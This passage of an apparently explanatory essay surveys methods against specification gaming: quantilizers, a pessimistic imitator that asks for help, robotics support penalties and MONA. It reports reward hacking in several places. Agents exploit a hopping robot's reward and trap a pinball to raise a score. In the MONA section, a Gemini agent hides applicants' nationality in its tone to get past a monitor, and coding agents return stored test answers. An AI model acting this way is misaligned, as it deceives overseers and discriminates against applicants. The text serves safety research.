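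The limit on harm also assumes that what the designers left out can only make things worse. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the case where people's ordinary behaviour also has hidden benefits. Suppose half the ways people do a job have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100. These effects average to zero across people, but if the stated reward favours the harmful half, the quantilizer loses 100 every time. With no limit on the hidden benefits and harms, the loss has no limit either, and only copying the whole human distribution gives any guarantee. The quantilizer in this example fails because it has narrowed to the wrong part of human behaviour, even though it never does anything unusual.

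Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, and a reinforcement learning agent learned to make it lean until it fell over. Another used the score in a pinball game as the reward, which an agent could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers copied only the human attempts that scored highest on these rewards.

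The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learning agents by the designers' true measure in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also did substantially better than copying all the human attempts on the hopping task. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than this plain imitation on pinball and on a task of driving a car out of a valley, even though pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. A shortage of data may have been part of the problem, since Carey had 380 human pinball games and the top tenth contained only 38.

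### An imitator that asks for help

A quantilizer needs a reference that doesn't overestimate how often people do harmful things. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with this property. It keeps a set of models of how a person behaves and weights each one by how well it has predicted the person so far. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

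Suppose two models of the late employee are equally plausible, and model 1 is correct.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average of the two | Lowest of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: work through the night | 50% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| B: ask for an extension | 30% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| C: ask a colleague | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| D: set off the fire alarm | 0.001% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| E: present a shorter report | 9.999% | 9% | 9.5% | 9% |
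| Ask the person what to do | none | none | none | 11% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the average, so it sets off the alarm about 500 times as often as the person does. The pessimistic imitator sets it off no more often than the person, because a single plausible model that almost rules out the alarm is enough, even if the imitator doesn't know which model is right.

A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a set fraction, α, of the combined weight of all the models ranked at least as high, including itself. The probability that the correct model always counts as plausible is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%. As long as the correct model counts as plausible, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the person would.

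Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that requests for help become rarer over time. If you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over an unlimited future, the expected total is finite. But their upper bound on this total grows with 1/α³ and exceeds 10³⁴ for the values above, so it is too large to be useful for estimating how often a real system would ask.

They also ran a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. In most of those steps no client needed a recommendation, so the imitator asked for help at a higher rate than 487 in 32,768 when it had something to decide.

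Cohen and colleagues, who studied the silent teacher, propose using the pessimistic imitator as the reference for a KL penalty. When the correct model qualifies, the imitator's probabilities never exceed the person's, so a policy's KL from the person is at most its KL from the imitator. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person, which wasn't true of an ordinary base model. If the correct model gives zero probability to something the person would never do, any policy with a finite KL from the imitator never does it either.

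But this corrects the reference without fixing the weakness of KL. Even against a perfect copy of the person, a budget of 2.32 nats would still allow policy M. In principle, a ratio cap measured against the pessimistic imitator would solve both problems, and the policy would ask for help whenever the cap left it too little to choose from.

Nobody could build the imitator when Cohen and colleagues proposed it, because it has to consider an enormous collection of possible models of the person. They leave open how to approximate it with a practical amount of computation. One idea is to train several neural networks and take the lowest of their predictions. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless developers have strong reason to think the networks cover every important possibility. If all the networks learned from the same data and wrongly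 gave the alarm a probability of 1%, the lowest prediction would also be 1%. The guarantee also assumes that one of the models describes the person exactly, which is unlikely for real people.

### Free choice among known actions

Robotics researchers have a more practical way to allow narrowing while discouraging departure. Robots often start from a base policy that imitates many human demonstrations, including some that are clumsy or for other tasks. If the demonstrations include grasping either of two objects, a robot that has to pick up one of them should stop reaching for the other. A KL penalty discourages this useful narrowing, while a strict rule against leaving the base policy's support forbids improvements just outside it.

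Xu, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *GSBR*, charge nothing for actions inside the support and charge for distance outside it. For each situation, their program draws a few actions from the base policy, usually eight. Around each action b it marks out a region of radius r, based on how far apart the sampled actions are. The penalty for an action a is zero inside these regions and otherwise

(distance from a to the nearest b − r)².

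The robot can therefore choose the same kind of grasp every time without penalty, and can make a small correction beyond the demonstrations if the expected gain outweighs the penalty. Across 19 simulated tasks, the method raised the average success rate from 33% for the base policy to 95%. The best of seven other methods reached 92%, but took longer to complete the tasks. Choosing the best of several base-policy actions, which cannot leave the support, reached 77%. With r set to zero, so that the penalty pulled the robot towards individual samples, the success rate on one group of tasks fell by about a third.

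If the support leaves out acts that hardly anyone performs, this kind of penalty separates the five-plan policies correctly, because N always chooses a known action and M often chooses an unknown one. But the penalty doesn't limit how common an act can become once it is inside the support. A harmful act that the base policy performs once in 100 attempts has about an 8% chance of appearing among eight samples, and if it does, it would incur no penalty in that situation.

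The method is also hard to transfer to language. A robot's action is a list of numbers, such as the positions of its joints, so similar actions usually have similar effects. In text, though, changing a program's time zone from "London" to "Kathmandu" alters only one word but shifts its clock by several hours. Developers would need a measure of distance between plans that reflects what the plans do. Xu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real robots.

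### Rewarding steps that an overseer can foresee

All these methods compare a policy's behaviour with a reference distribution. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead changes which steps earn reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step becomes more likely if it leads to a high reward later, even when nobody understands why it helped. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains each step only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing the result. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

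The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on invented loan applications. A version of the language model Gemini first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A separate model penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Gemini could therefore earn more reward by finding a way to pass the nationality along.

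With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's tone depended on the applicant's nationality. It described a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described the same figures as leaving "very little disposable income". The agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities.

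The agent trained with MONA had the same overseer and the same rewards for each step. It scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made almost no difference. Its rewriting step received no reward from the later decision, so training did not reward hiding a signal there. The results were similar in all five runs of each method.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The agent trained in the ordinary way still hid the information in its tone, probably because Gemini already tended not to mention nationality. The penalty therefore can't have been the only reason for the hidden signal.

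The hidden signal returned under MONA when approval depended on results. In this version, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the researchers used the copy's score as the approval for the rewritten text. The agent learned to influence the copy through tone. An overseer therefore has to base approval on whether a step seems useful, not on whether it turned out to work.

People discriminate by nationality too, and a slightly gloomy summary is ordinary writing, so comparing either step with human text might have revealed nothing odd. MONA blocked the plan because no overseer had a reason to approve of the gloomy tone. But MONA can't stop an agent from misbehaving in a single step. A coding agent could recognise the expected tests and return stored answers, and an agent rewarded as soon as it sets the clock to Kathmandu would keep setting it that way unless the overseer objected.

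Farquhar and colleagues concede that move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because people did not foresee its value. In the strictest version of MONA, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task in their own way, which keeps the agent close to plans people would produce. Farquhar and colleagues expect a looser version, in which the overseer only has to see why the step is useful, to be better in many cases, since people can judge many plans they could not have devised. In 2025, they advised developers to improve their monitoring first and save MONA for more capable systems.

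MONA's training objective has no term for variety. Overseers who trust familiar steps will rate them higher, as raters do with familiar text, and an agent could earn full approval by locking the file every time.
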